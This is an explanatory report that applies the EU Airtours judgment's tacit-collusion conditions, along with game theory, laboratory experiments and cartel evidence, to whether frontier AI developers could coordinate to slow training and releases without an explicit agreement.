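# Could AI developers tacitly coordinate to slow down? The Airtours conditions applied to compute and release pacing

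## What did the Airtours judgment decide?

A few companies build the most capable AI systems, and many people inside and outside those companies think they should build them more slowly. Governments could force them to, or the companies could sign an agreement. Could they also slow down without an agreement, each holding back because it expects the others to do the same, and to start racing again if it doesn't? Competition lawyers know this pattern from other industries, where they treat it as a harm to prevent. In the European Union, their standard test for whether it can last comes from the 2002 Airtours judgment, which concerned British package holidays.

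In law and economics, *tacit collusion* means that firms hold back from competing because each expects the others to retaliate if it competes harder, without any agreement between them. In *explicit collusion*, firms arrange the same restraint by agreement or direct communication, as in a classic cartel. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A *training run* is the computation that produces or improves a model. It happens inside data centres, before any release, and its *training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations it uses. *Pacing* means deliberately developing or releasing more capable models more slowly than a company would under competition. This report covers coordination between companies and the people who run them, not whether AI agents might collude among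 themselves.

### The bid for First Choice

On 29 April 1999 Airtours, a British tour operator, announced plans to buy all the shares of a competitor, First Choice. At the time, four firms sold most of the package holidays that British customers took in Europe and North Africa. The Court of First Instance's judgment, *Airtours plc v Commission of the European Communities* (2002), gives two estimates of their market shares. The European Commission, which reviews large mergers in the EU, put Thomson at 27%, Airtours at 21%, Thomas Cook at 20% and First Choice at 11%, or 79% together. Airtours' own figures added up to 85.5%. All four also owned charter airlines and travel agencies. The next largest operator was Cosmos with 2.9%, followed by two firms with 1.7% each and several hundred small operators with no more than 1% each.

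The Commission prohibited the merger on 22 September 1999 on the ground of *collective dominance*, not dominance by the merged firm alone. Collective dominance is the EU law concept of several independent firms together holding a dominant position. What it required was unsettled at the time, and a case note on the judgment, *Case T-342/99 Airtours v. Commission*, describes its meaning as "shrouded in uncertainty". The Commission argued that the three remaining large operators would, without any explicit agreement, each offer fewer holidays than expected demand called for, which would raise prices and profits. The court said that collective dominance arises when each member of the group, aware of their common interests, comes to see a lasting common policy of selling above competitive prices as "possible, economically rational, and hence preferable" (paragraph 61).

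The alleged coordination therefore concerned capacity, meaning the number of holidays on offer, not price. Airtours had objected that each operator charged several thousand different prices and that operators could not tacitly agree on all of them. The Commission replied that they did not need to, because market share depended on how much capacity each operator put on sale. Operators fixed nearly all of their capacity long before the season. Planning for summer 1999 began about 18 months ahead, in October or November 1997. The first brochures came out around April or May 1998, and after that an operator could add perhaps 10% to its capacity.

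This makes the case a much closer parallel to AI than the usual example of collusion, in which a petrol station can read its rival's price off a sign. A frontier developer also commits itself early, ordering chips, securing data-centre space and starting a training run months before customers can see the product. In both industries, a rival would need to know a quantity that the firm decides in private, well before anything goes on sale.

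### The three conditions

In paragraph 62 the court set out three conditions that the Commission has to establish before it can find collective dominance of this kind:

1. *Monitoring.* Each member of the group must have a means of knowing whether the others are adopting the common policy and keeping to it. It is not enough that all of them understand that restraint pays. The market must be transparent enough for each to learn, "sufficiently precisely and quickly", how the others' conduct is evolving.
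2. *Deterrence.* The coordination must be sustainable over time, so there must be a lasting incentive not to depart from the common policy. Each member must know that if it competes hard for market share the rest will answer in kind, "so that it would derive no benefit from its initiative".
3. *No disruption by outsiders.* The foreseeable reaction of current and future competitors, and of consumers, must not jeopardise the results that the group expects from the common policy.

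Airtours had argued for these conditions and the Commission had accepted them in its pleadings, so the parties mainly disputed the evidence, not the test. The Commission had to produce "convincing evidence" (paragraph 63). It did not dispute that the four large operators were competing at the time of the bid, which made its task harder because it then had to show that going from four firms to three would change how they behaved.

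### Seeing a rival's capacity

The Commission thought the large operators could see one another's plans well enough, for three reasons. No operator drew up a completely new programme each year, so last season's programme was a good guide to the next. The large operators also dealt with the same hotels and bought or swapped seats on one another's aircraft, which gave them some knowledge of planned changes. And an operator that wanted to grow substantially had to buy or lease aircraft, which it could not keep secret.

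The judges first considered why an operator would need transparency (paragraph 159). While setting its own capacity, it would need to be sure that it was following the same policy as the others. Later, it would need to detect any changes the others made and distinguish deviations from ordinary adjustments to demand. On the evidence, the judges thought an operator could do none of this reliably.

Airtours served about 50 destinations from 21 British airports, which gave more than 1,000 combinations, and it changed them a good deal from season to season. For summer 1999 it raised capacity to Fuerteventura by 19%, while cutting departures there from Manchester by 13% and raising those from Cardiff by 42%. A rival who noticed the Manchester cut would have wrongly concluded that total capacity to Fuerteventura was falling. Past figures were little help either, because Airtours' planned capacity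 differed from earlier seasons' by between 7.5% and 18.6%, in a market that the Commission itself thought was growing by 3 to 4% a year.

The court also rejected the supposed channels of information. Hotels preferred to let their rooms to operators from different countries, so two British firms often did not meet at the same hotel. Operators generally swapped seats one for one, which does not show whether either side is growing. Firms announced large aircraft purchases only after they had set their initial capacity, too late to help a rival who was still planning. Demand was also volatile. The British took 26 million foreign holidays in 1995, 23.25 million in 1996 and 27.25 million in 1997. When demand varies this much, an operator who sees a competitor expanding cannot easily tell whether the competitor is cheating or has made a more optimistic forecast.

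In paragraph 176, the judges thought it much more difficult, as a rule, to detect and interpret a decision to cut back than a decision to expand, especially when demand is rising. This matters because tacit restraint depends on firms recognising one another's restraint. The same difficulty seems to apply to AI. A developer that has released nothing for six months may be holding back, may be stuck, or may be halfway through its largest training run yet.

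The judgment establishes somewhat less about tour operators than its length suggests. Much of the detail came from Airtours, and the judges repeatedly note that the Commission had not challenged it. They also accepted that a market with three large firms would be somewhat more transparent than one with four, since the number of pairs of competitors would fall from six to three, but they found that the Commission had not shown the increase to be large enough.

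### Punishing a firm that broke ranks

The Commission had wavered on deterrence. Its decision stated that collective dominance did not require a strict retaliation mechanism, but also that there was considerable scope for retaliation. The court held that the Commission had to establish deterrents strong enough that no member would find it worthwhile to depart from the common course, but did not have to prove a specific retaliation mechanism of a given severity (paragraph 195).

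The Commission argued that the threat of a glut would be the main deterrent to cheating. In 1995 the operators had all overestimated demand, had to clear unsold holidays at heavy discounts and lost a lot of money, and the Commission argued that nobody would risk provoking a repeat. The judges did not think 1995 was a fair comparison. Before that glut, every operator, large and small, had expanded in response to the same optimistic signs, whereas under the Commission's theory the market would start from a deliberate shortage. If one firm cheated, a glut could follow only a season later, and only if the others expanded far beyond the growth in demand.

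The other firms could retaliate within the same season by adding up to 10% to their capacity until the February before the summer. But holidays put together that late tend to have inconvenient flights and poor rooms, and they sell badly against those the cheating firm had planned a year before. The cheating firm would keep the advantage of having moved first, and the firms punishing it would be left with the worst holidays to sell. Waiting for the following season would avoid this problem, but demand would have shifted by then, and a response of that size took a long time to arrange.

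Finally, the Commission suggested that Thomson and Thomas Cook could retaliate through their travel agencies, by removing a cheating operator's brochures from the racks and steering customers elsewhere. If Airtours were the target, this would affect only 16% of its sales, and Thomson and Thomas Cook would lose the sales commission they earned on those bookings.

The judges reasoned that, because the other operators would struggle to detect a deviation at the planning stage, the deterrents did not appear "capable of coming into play" (paragraph 199). The conditions are therefore less separate than they look. Slow detection weakens any punishment, and slow punishment is a weaker deterrent even when detection is quick. In this case the punishment was to add more capacity, which had the same long lead time as the deviation.

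### The several hundred small operators

The Commission had argued that small operators could not compete with the large ones because they lacked scale and did not own airlines or shops. The judges thought the Commission should have asked whether hundreds of small firms, taken together, could offer enough extra holidays to make up for a shortage the large ones had created on purpose, not whether any one of them could grow into a rival to Thomson (paragraph 213).

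There was some evidence that smaller operators could expand when the large ones restricted capacity. After the bad season of 1995, the three largest operators cut or froze their capacity, and in 1996 several smaller ones grew quickly: Kuoni Travel by 20%, Virgin Holidays by 28%, Direct Holidays by 68% and Sun Express by 109%. Small operators also tended to set their capacity after the large ones had made their main decisions, so they were well placed to notice a shortage.

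To expand, the small operators would need aircraft seats and a way to reach customers, and the court examined both. After the merger the three large groups would have supplied less than half of the charter seats sold to other firms. Carriers based at the destinations had supplied more than a million seats in 1998, and scheduled and low-cost airlines could provide others at little extra cost relative to the price of a holiday. Independent agencies sold nearly 40% of the packages that went through travel agencies, and telephone and internet sales made up about 20% of the total. The judges also observed that the large operators did not control the markets for the services needed to make and sell a package holiday (paragraph 217), which bears directly on AI. If the large operators had owned most of the aircraft and hotel beds, the small ones could have expanded far less.

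The evidence on potential entrants supported the same conclusion. The UK's Monopolies and Mergers Commission had found in 1997 that "players come and go" and that there were no significant barriers to entry, and Airtours named the continental operators TUI and Neckermann as firms that could enter quickly. The European Commission had stressed that individual holidaymakers have no bargaining power. The judges agreed but considered this irrelevant, because a customer who cannot negotiate with Thomson can still book with a smaller firm. They also considered how hotel owners would react. If the large operators stopped booking a hotel's rooms, the owner would let them to somebody else, and they might not be available to the large operators the next year.

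On 6 June 2002 the court annulled the prohibition, concluding that the Commission had blocked the deal "without having proved to the requisite legal standard" that collective dominance would result (paragraph 294). The court did not find that tacit collusion among tour operators was impossible, and people who cite the case for that claim overstate the ruling.

### What Impala added

The three conditions in paragraph 62 leave out the ability to reach a common policy as a condition of its own. Firms need such a policy before they can monitor it, and if they never speak, they have to arrive at it separately. According to Mondaq's *Court of First Instance annuls Commission decision in the Airtours/First Choice merger*, Airtours had argued that collusion requires firms to be able to reach a coordinated position, as well as to detect deviations from it and punish them.

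The Airtours test came up again in *Bertelsmann and Sony v Impala*, a case about a joint venture between the record companies Sony and BMG. The Commission had cleared the deal, and Impala, an association of independent music companies, challenged the clearance. According to Oxera's *The Impala judgement* (2007), the Commission reasoned that the large record companies could punish a deviating firm by keeping its songs off compilation albums, which made up 15 to 20% of the market. But certain discounts from list prices kept the companies from fully monitoring one another, so the Commission thought coordination could not hold. The Court of First Instance annulled the clearance in 2006. In 2008 the higher court, the Court of Justice, set that judgment aside and sent the case back.

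The Court of Justice accepted the Airtours conditions but warned against checking them mechanically, one at a time. Crowell & Moring's *European Court Issues Landmark Judgment on Mergers in Concentrated Markets* quotes paragraph 125, under which an authority has to consider "the overall economic mechanism of a hypothetical tacit coordination". Transparency therefore has to be assessed in relation to a particular scheme. The record companies' list prices were easy to see, but some of their discounts were not. Whether that matters depends on what the firms would be holding constant, what would count as cheating, and whether a rival could see that cheating.

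The judges also added the missing step, reasoning that tacit coordination is more likely where competitors can easily arrive at a common perception of how it should work, and in particular of what to coordinate on. Firms that cannot talk need something that stands out to all of them without discussion, such as a published price or last year's market shares. The *Airtours* judges had come close to this point when they noted that stable historic shares make tacit collusion easier, since each firm can set its output in proportion to its past share (paragraph 111). They read the evidence as showing that the tour operators' shares had changed too much to be used this way. For AI developers, finding such a reference point may be as hard as monitoring, because it is far from obvious what number would define a common pace.

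### The new merger guidelines

In 2004 the Commission wrote the test into its guidelines on horizontal mergers, which are mergers between competitors. The guidelines start with how easily firms can reach a common understanding on the terms of coordination. They then set three conditions for coordination to last. Firms must be able to monitor each other sufficiently, there must be a credible deterrent, and outsiders must not be able to undo the result.

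The Commission adopted a replacement for these guidelines on 7 December 2026, which applies to mergers notified from 1 January 2027 (The Brussels Times, *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats*, 2026). EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) lists coordination among the subjects on which the guidance is updated and refined. The consultation draft of April 2026, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2026), already showed the structure of the test in the three headings of its section on coordination: "Reaching terms of coordination", "Deviation from coordination: monitoring and deterrence", and "Disruption of coordination". The Impala step comes first, and monitoring and deterrence share a heading, which fits how the *Airtours* judges had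 linked them.

Two changes in the draft would matter for any comparison with AI. The Commission recognised that firms that are not alike can coordinate, including by following a leader. It also considered a return to normal competition a sufficient deterrent in most cases. This is a more relaxed standard than in *Airtours*, where the judges did not accept that the threat of a return to oversupply was enough by itself. The two positions are compatible, because the judges objected that in this market the punishment would come too late and cost the firms imposing it too much, but the Commission has clearly changed its default position. Guidelines bind the Commission but not the courts, so the judgments remain the authority on what the Commission has to prove.

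### Using a merger test outside mergers

The European Commission (2026), in its account of the reform, describes the task of merger control as deciding whether a proposed deal would "significantly impede effective competition". Authorities make this decision in advance, and they use the Airtours conditions to predict whether the firms left after a merger could sustain a common policy. If the firms could, the authority has a reason to block the deal.

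Applied to pacing, the Airtours conditions help predict whether firms could coordinate, not judge whether they should. There is good reason to think the conditions can be used this way. Oxera's *Package deal* argues that they reflect basic economic theory about coordination between competitors and are therefore relevant to any form of collusion, including cartels. They don't depend on whether the public gains or loses from the restraint. Firms that wanted to sell fewer holidays at higher prices and firms that wanted to train dangerous models more slowly would face the same practical difficulties: agreeing on a standard without talking, seeing whether the others kept to it, deterring departures and coping with everyone outside the group. Whether the law would be more tolerant of the firms slowing down training is a separate question.

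Some things change when the judgment is applied to AI developers. In *Airtours* the Commission bore the burden of proof, so any doubt counted towards finding that the market would stay competitive. A forecast about AI developers has no such default, and has to estimate how much less likely poor monitoring makes restraint. The judges also compared a market before and after a merger, and there is no merger here. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a change in what developers can see of one another or do to one another, such as a rule that forced them to disclose their training runs.

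The largest difference is probably in the firms' incentives. A tour operator that broke ranks without being punished earned more money. A developer that breaks ranks may also earn more, but if the danger from AI is real, it raises the chance of a disaster that would harm it too. A developer that believed this would need less deterrence than Airtours did, but others would need just as much.

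## Why does tacit collusion depend on monitoring, punishment and outsiders?

A firm that is holding back along with its rivals can always stop. If it does, it earns more until the others notice and respond, and less afterwards. Economists model this choice as a repeated game, in which the same firms face the same decision each period and never know which period will be the last. All three Airtours conditions follow from comparing the early gain with the later loss in that game. The same comparison gives a rough idea of how much secrecy is possible before tacit collusion fails.

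### The condition for restraint

Suppose a firm earns C per period when every firm holds back, D when it competes hard while the others hold back, and N when every firm competes. D is the largest of the three and N the smallest. The firm's *discount factor*, d, is the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. A *deviation* is a departure from the common restraint. The *detection lag*, L, is the number of periods before rivals learn of the deviation, and the *punishment* is their response, which makes deviating unprofitable. In the simplest version, rivals compete normally from the moment they find out and never return to restraint.

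A firm that always holds back earns C + dC + d²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − d). A firm that deviates earns D for L periods and N from then on, which adds up to (D(1 − d^L) + N × d^L)/(1 − d). Holding back pays at least as well when

d^L ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

Let C = 10, D = 16 and N = 4, so the ratio on the right is 6/12, or 0.5. If rivals notice a deviation after one period, any firm with a discount factor of at least 0.5 will hold back. A firm with a discount factor of 0.98 will hold back even if rivals take about 34 periods to notice, because 0.98³⁴ is just over 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is about 6.6 periods.

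Each Airtours condition corresponds to one term in the formula. Monitoring determines the lag, L. Deterrence depends on N. If punishment left a deviating firm with a profit of 7 instead of 4, the ratio would rise to 0.67, and the longest lag the more patient firm could tolerate would fall from 34 periods to 20. Outsiders affect C. If they took enough business to cut the group members' profits from 10 to 8, the ratio would also rise to 0.67. If punishment cost a deviating firm nothing, or outsiders took the whole gain from restraint, the ratio would be 1, and the firms could not sustain collusion however patient they were or however closely they monitored each other.

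The other firms must also be willing to carry out the punishment. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, requires that the punishment cost the deviating firm enough to deter it, and that imposing it be in the other firms' interest once the deviation has happened. A return to normal competition easily meets the second requirement, because a firm that expects its rivals to compete does best by competing too. Harsher punishments, such as a price war that pushes profits below their normal level, also cost the firms that impose them, so those firms need a long-term reason to carry them out. Some firms look for a cheaper punishment that hurts only the offender. In one EU case, shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with a targeted company's ships.

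### How patient are the firms?

A period in the formula can be any length. If it is a month and a firm discounts the future at 10% a year, the firm's monthly discount factor is about 0.992. With the profits in the example, the firm would hold back even if its rivals took seven years to notice a deviation. If firms were impatient only because of interest rates, slow monitoring would hardly matter.

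Firms also discount the future because the contest may end. If it ends with probability q in each period, and nobody earns anything from it afterwards, the effective discount factor is d(1 − q). An 8% chance per period lowers the factor from 0.98 to about 0.90, and the tolerable lag from 34 periods to fewer than seven. In the monthly example, a 2% chance each month, which gives roughly even odds that the contest will end within three years, is enough to reduce the tolerable lag from seven years to about two.

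This calculation assumes that the contest ends by chance and that its end hurts every firm equally, whether or not it has deviated. But AI developers may believe that going faster makes them more likely to win outright. For a developer that believes this, the gain from deviating includes the chance of a win that its rivals can't reverse, so it has much less reason to hold back than the formula implies.

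Collusion is also harder to sustain with more firms. Suppose n equal firms sell the same product and compete on price. While they hold back, each earns 1/n of the total profit. A firm that slightly undercuts the rest takes the whole market until they respond, after which nobody makes any profit. So D = nC and N = 0, and if the others respond after one period, the condition becomes d ≥ 1 − 1/n. The minimum discount factor is 0.5 for two firms, 0.75 for four and 0.8 for five. Five firms can sustain collusion with a response lag of at most 11 periods if the discount factor is 0.98, and about two if it is 0.9. In the monthly example with a 2% chance of the contest ending, the limit for five firms is about eight months.

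These figures are only benchmarks, because AI developers sell somewhat different products and many customers would not switch to one that was slightly better or cheaper. This makes deviating less profitable but punishment milder, and Ivaldi and colleagues consider the overall effect of such differences ambiguous.

### When bad luck looks like cheating

The discussion so far assumes that firms learn of a rival's deviation late but with certainty. Often a firm sees only a possible sign of cheating, such as a drop in its own sales. Ivaldi and colleagues credit George Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) with first stressing this problem, and Edward Green and Robert Porter (1984) with an early formal analysis. Ivaldi and colleagues present a simplified version with two firms, each of which sees only its own price and sales. Demand might disappear in any period, so a firm that sells nothing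 can't tell whether there were no customers or its rival undercut it.

The firms can't ignore a bad period, because then each could undercut the other and blame the market. The best they can do is keep prices high until one of them sells nothing, fight a price war for a fixed number of periods, and then return to high prices. If the price war is long enough, neither firm cheats, but price wars still happen because demand sometimes disappears. Both firms can work out that the other hasn't cheated, but they have to fight anyway, because cheating would be profitable if bad periods went unpunished.

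Profits from collusion fall quickly as the signal gets worse. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% chance of bad luck in each period, a two-period price war is enough to deter cheating, and the firms lose about 15% of what they would earn if they could tell bad luck from cheating. If the chance is 30%, price wars have to last four periods, and the firms lose nearly half of those earnings. Above about 44%, no price war, however long, deters cheating.

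AI developers trying to slow down together might not learn of a rival's training run until the rival released a model. Even then, they might not know whether the model was better because the rival had abandoned the slowdown or because its researchers had found a better method. Faster reporting would shorten the delay, but it would not show what caused the improvement.

### Which markets make restraint easier?

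Other market features raise or lower the minimum discount factor. Ivaldi and colleagues work out many of these effects for two firms that detect deviations after one period. In the table, each growth rate, swing or probability is 20%.

| Feature of the market | Minimum discount factor | Value at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None of those below | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Demand grows by a fraction g each period | 1/(2(1 + g)) | 0.42 |
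| Demand is randomly above or below average by a fraction e | (1 + e)/(2 + e) | 0.55 |
| An outsider enters with probability m and competes the profit away for that period | 1/(2 − m) | 0.56 |
| A breakthrough drives a firm's rivals out with probability r | 1/(2(1 − r)) | 0.63 |

Market growth helps sustain tacit collusion because it makes the future profits a firm would lose by deviating larger relative to today's. Two qualifications matter for AI. First, growth tends to attract entrants. Second, where customers are reluctant to switch products, a firm that gets ahead may keep its lead after the others respond, and growth makes that lead more valuable too.

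Restraint is also easier when firms are similar. A firm with lower costs gains more by deviating and loses less in a price war. Unequal capacity also makes restraint harder. In one of the models in the report, two firms cannot expand beyond fixed limits, and the minimum discount factor equals the larger firm's share of their combined capacity. It is 0.5 when the firms have equal capacity and 0.67 when one has twice as much as the other. The group can give the stronger firm a bigger share of the market to discourage it from deviating, but the weaker one then has more reason to cheat, and firms that don't communicate would struggle to settle on the right division. An unusually impatient firm creates a similar problem. Two patient firms with a discount factor of 0.8 can keep a third with a discount factor of only 0.4 from deviating, but they have to leave it 60% of the market.

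Frequent interaction makes tacit collusion easier to sustain because firms can punish deviations sooner. Capacity decisions are usually infrequent and hard to reverse, so a firm can present its rivals with a fait accompli. In work on a merger of paper producers, the economist Kai-Uwe Kühn found no scope for collusion on capacity when demand is constant and plants never wear out. Another economist, Bruno Jullien, found that the effect on collusion is ambiguous when demand grows or capacity wears out, because the firm that expanded first can be overtaken later. AI looks more like Jullien's case, since rivals can't undo a completed training run but can make the resulting model obsolete.

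The report treats low entry barriers, infrequent interaction and rapid innovation as close to decisive, since any one of them makes collusion an unlikely concern. It also briefly discusses collusion over research and development, the closest it comes to pacing. Research is hard to observe, and its results are uncertain and slow to arrive, so the economists judge such collusion "very unlikely". They offer no model for this, and they had in mind firms that cared only about profit. Still, the formula and the price-war model also give reason to think that uncertainty and delay would make collusion harder.

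### What happens in the laboratory

A group that meets the condition may still compete. If every firm expects the others to compete in every period, each does best by competing too, however patient it is. Theory can identify which outcomes could last, but not which one a group will reach. Experiments can help because the experimenter controls the number of firms and whether they can talk.

In *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) recruited 168 students to play firms in groups of two, four, six or eight. In each period, every player chose a whole-number price from 0 to 100. Production was free, and 300 simulated consumers all bought from the cheapest firm, or split their purchases if prices tied. Everyone then saw all the prices. The same players stayed together for at least 20 periods, after which the game had a 5/6 chance of continuing each time. In the main sessions,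 six groups of each size played once without communicating, then again with a minute of typed chat before each period. The table gives the average selling price, leaving out the first five periods.

| Firms | Minimum discount factor | Price without talk | Price with talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

With the continuation probability of 0.83 as the discount factor, four firms should be able to hold the price at 100, and eight should not. But the silent groups of four ended up near zero, while groups of eight that could talk got more than half of the maximum. The silent groups had perfect monitoring and could punish a deviation in the next period. On this evidence, a group of four can fully satisfy the first two Airtours conditions and still fail to collude.

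Some players tried to lead by example with high prices. In the silent groups of eight, the average posted price was 29, but the average selling price was 1.1, since one low price was enough to undercut all the high ones. Pacing has a similar weakness, because the fastest developer determines how quickly the frontier moves.

Groups that choose quantities, as the tour operators in effect did, show much the same pattern. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, tested groups of two to five. Pairs colluded to some extent, groups of three produced roughly what self-interested firms would produce in a single round, and groups of four or five were "never collusive". Oechssler, Roomets and Roth gave players more time to learn to trust one another by letting groups play for 1,200 periods. The pairs gradually became collusive, but none of the groups of four became so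 permanently. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists several further studies in which smaller groups colluded more, though the size of the effect varies, and in one it was not significant among managers.

### What talking adds

In Fonseca and Normann's experiment, players who could chat mostly used the time to settle on a price. More than half of their groups agreed on 100, and all their members charged it in the first period. None of the silent groups managed this, not even the pairs. Communication also helped players recover from cheating. In 19 cases, someone in a group that had been charging 100 dropped to 99, and in eight of those the players talked it over and avoided any further fall in price.

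Threats worked less well. In one group of eight, a player reacted to a run of deviations by repeatedly threatening to charge almost nothing and then agreeing to one more try. When two players finally carried out the punishment, it had no effect, and the price averaged 38 over the remaining seven periods.

The content of the communication matters too. In *Communication and Market Sharing*, Freitag, Roux and Thöni (2020) found that "soft" information, meaning unverifiable statements about what firms would do, raised prices substantially, while "hard" information, meaning verifiable facts about what they had done, raised them only slightly. Andres found that communication raised prices only when it was very explicit about how the cartel planned to behave. For AI, the monitoring condition seems to call for verified reports of past training runs, but clear statements of intent may do more to produce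 restraint, and they are also closer to explicit collusion.

Talking can help a group keep prices high even after the talking stops. Fonseca and Normann reversed the order for six more groups of four, which chatted first and then played in silence. Once the chat had stopped, their average price was 67, compared with 6 for groups that had never talked. Groups that played two silent phases showed no comparable improvement, so practice alone does not explain the difference. The figure is imprecise because there were only six groups and their results varied widely, and prices drifted down during the silent phase. Still, the result suggests that a group with a history of open discussion can coordinate in silence better than a group of strangers.

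### How long do real cartels last?

Students playing for about £14 each have little at stake. Evidence from real cartels shows that several firms can sustain restraint for years. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2010) studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels had an average of 7.4 members and lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7. Fewer than a tenth lasted two years or less.

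All of these firms talked to one another, however, and most did much more. Four-fifths of the cartels exchanged data on sales, production or prices. Members of a cartonboard cartel sent their figures to Fides, a Zurich company that combined them and sent back totals. Four-fifths also divided up territories or customers, which made cheating easier to spot. A third had rules for compensating members whose sales fell short. In the vitamin A cartel, a producer that finished the year well above its quota had to buy vitamins from the others. This kind of arrangement addresses the problem of bad luck because firms can correct an imbalance without first deciding whether anyone has cheated, but it is hard to imagine firms setting one up without talking.

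Almost all the cartels threatened punishment, but only 19% carried it out, which is fewer than the simple theory might suggest. Those that did punish were significantly more likely to collapse. Cartels already in trouble have more occasion to punish, so this doesn't show that punishment causes collapse. But the pattern fits the laboratory evidence, in which price wars were often a sign that an arrangement was failing.

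Antitrust authorities ended nearly four-fifths of the cartels, sometimes after a member had turned the others in. About a sixth broke up earlier because of cheating or growing competition from outside. Cheating was the main cause in six cases, including an aluminium phosphide cartel that lasted only eleven months. Chinese producers outside the vitamin B6 cartel increased their share of the world market from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the cartel's members gave up the following year.

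The evidence on patience is mixed. Market interest rates had no clear effect on the 81 cartels, but a cartel was more likely to break up if one of its members was close to bankruptcy. In *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow (2015) studied a larger sample of more than 500 cartels that the US Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, and found that cartels were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high, as the theory predicts. The finding on bankruptcy may be more useful for AI developers, because a developer that needs its next model to raise money or stay in business will care little about a punishment that comes two years later.

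These samples contain only cartels that authorities caught, so they are likely to miss very short-lived ones, which may have dissolved before anyone noticed. They also leave out tacit collusion. In the international sample, the four largest firms held an average of 75% of their industry, which might have made tacit collusion easier, yet the firms still held meetings that could send their executives to prison. Levenstein and Suslow suggest this was because most of them sold to other businesses at private prices, which makes tacit collusion much harder.

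### Four or five firms that do not talk

For four or five equal firms with no history of communication, the evidence suggests that tacit collusion would fail. The condition for restraint is demanding at that size, though patient firms with quick monitoring would meet it. But in laboratory experiments, groups that don't communicate fail even when they meet it, which suggests that better monitoring of training runs would not be enough by itself. Chassang and Ortner (2022), in *Regulating Collusion*, note that a firm can lose heavily if it holds back while the others don't, so each needs some assurance before it starts. Davies, Olczak and Coles (2007), in *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, inferred from the European Commission's merger decisions that it regarded tacit collusion as rare and largely confined to two firms of similar size, though those decisions don't show how often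 tacit collusion occurs.

The laboratory groups had some advantages that AI developers lack. The players were equals, nobody could invent anything, and everyone could see exactly what the others had done. But the players were also anonymous, couldn't make public statements, and had only a few pounds at stake. A developer can announce its intentions publicly, and its executives and their rivals may have spent years discussing the same risks. The results for groups that had talked earlier suggest that this could matter a good deal. The experiments also didn't include any danger shared by all the players.

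## When does holding back pay if all developers share a risk of disaster?

Unlike a firm that cheats on a price-fixing arrangement, a developer that speeds up also endangers itself if the danger from AI is real. It therefore has some reason to hold back even if nobody would find out that it had sped up.

A shared risk also changes the punishment for deviating, because developers that responded by racing would increase a risk they face themselves. Whether the shared risk makes tacit restraint easier therefore depends on how large it is compared with what a firm can earn by going faster.

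### A race against a safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose, at every moment, how fast to develop their technology, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or how prepared institutions are, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

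The risk of disaster depends on the capability of the more capable firm. There is no risk while that capability is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen at any time. The *hazard rate*, λ, is the chance per unit of time that the disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. The hazard may rise with the distance above the threshold, and it continues during a pause until safety catches up.

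A firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns exp(αA − βB) per unit of time, where α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profits and β how much its rival's progress lowers them. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

Pacing means that both firms advance along the threshold at speed g and face no risk. The value of doing this forever, as a multiple of current profits, is 1/(r − g(α − β)). If both race, their profits grow faster but they face the hazard, and with a constant hazard the value is 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when

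λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra growth in each firm's profits when both race instead of pacing. A firm that raced while its rival kept pacing regardless would gain even more, because the rival would take less from it. Its profits would grow faster by (1 − g)α, so it would want to race whenever the hazard was below that figure.

### Three ranges of danger

Fudenberg and Koh's main result uses these two cutoffs. Suppose α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, and the hazard is constant above the threshold. The lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), is then 0.5, and the upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, is 1.0.

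| Hazard | What the firms can sustain | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only | Both firms prefer racing together to pacing together |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing or pacing | Both prefer pacing together, but each would gain by racing alone if the other never responded |
| Above 1.0 | Pacing only | Even a firm whose rival always races would slow down for a while if it were in the lead |

These results assume that firms' strategies depend only on their current positions. If the hazard rises with distance, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the rising hazard.

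Only the middle range resembles the problem in *Airtours*. There, each firm holds back only because it expects the other to respond if it races. Below that range, the firms have no common interest in restraint, so monitoring would serve no purpose. Above it, a firm whose rival is holding back would do the same even if it could race in secret.

In the middle range, a *grim trigger* can sustain pacing. Both firms pace until either one stops, and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove this for a much wider class of profit functions, provided the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff. Two firms that start level on the threshold can pace permanently if and only if each values joint pacing at least as highly as joint racing at every capability level along the way. The threat to race is credible for the same reason as in the standard game. In addition, if the firms are level, one firm slowing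 down alone would not reduce the danger, because its rival would still be pushing the frontier forward.

Patience was central to the standard repeated game, but it hardly seems to matter here because each firm sees the other's speed instantly. With no detection lag, the condition in the standard game also reduces to whether the firms prefer restraint by all to competition by all.

The lower cutoff is demanding for firms that care only about profit. If racing together would make each firm's profits grow 20 percentage points a year faster than pacing would, the firms would prefer to pace only if the hazard was at least 0.2 a year, which is about an 18% chance of disaster every year. Faster safety research makes restraint more attractive because firms then give up less growth by pacing. If g were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 0.2 and 0.4.

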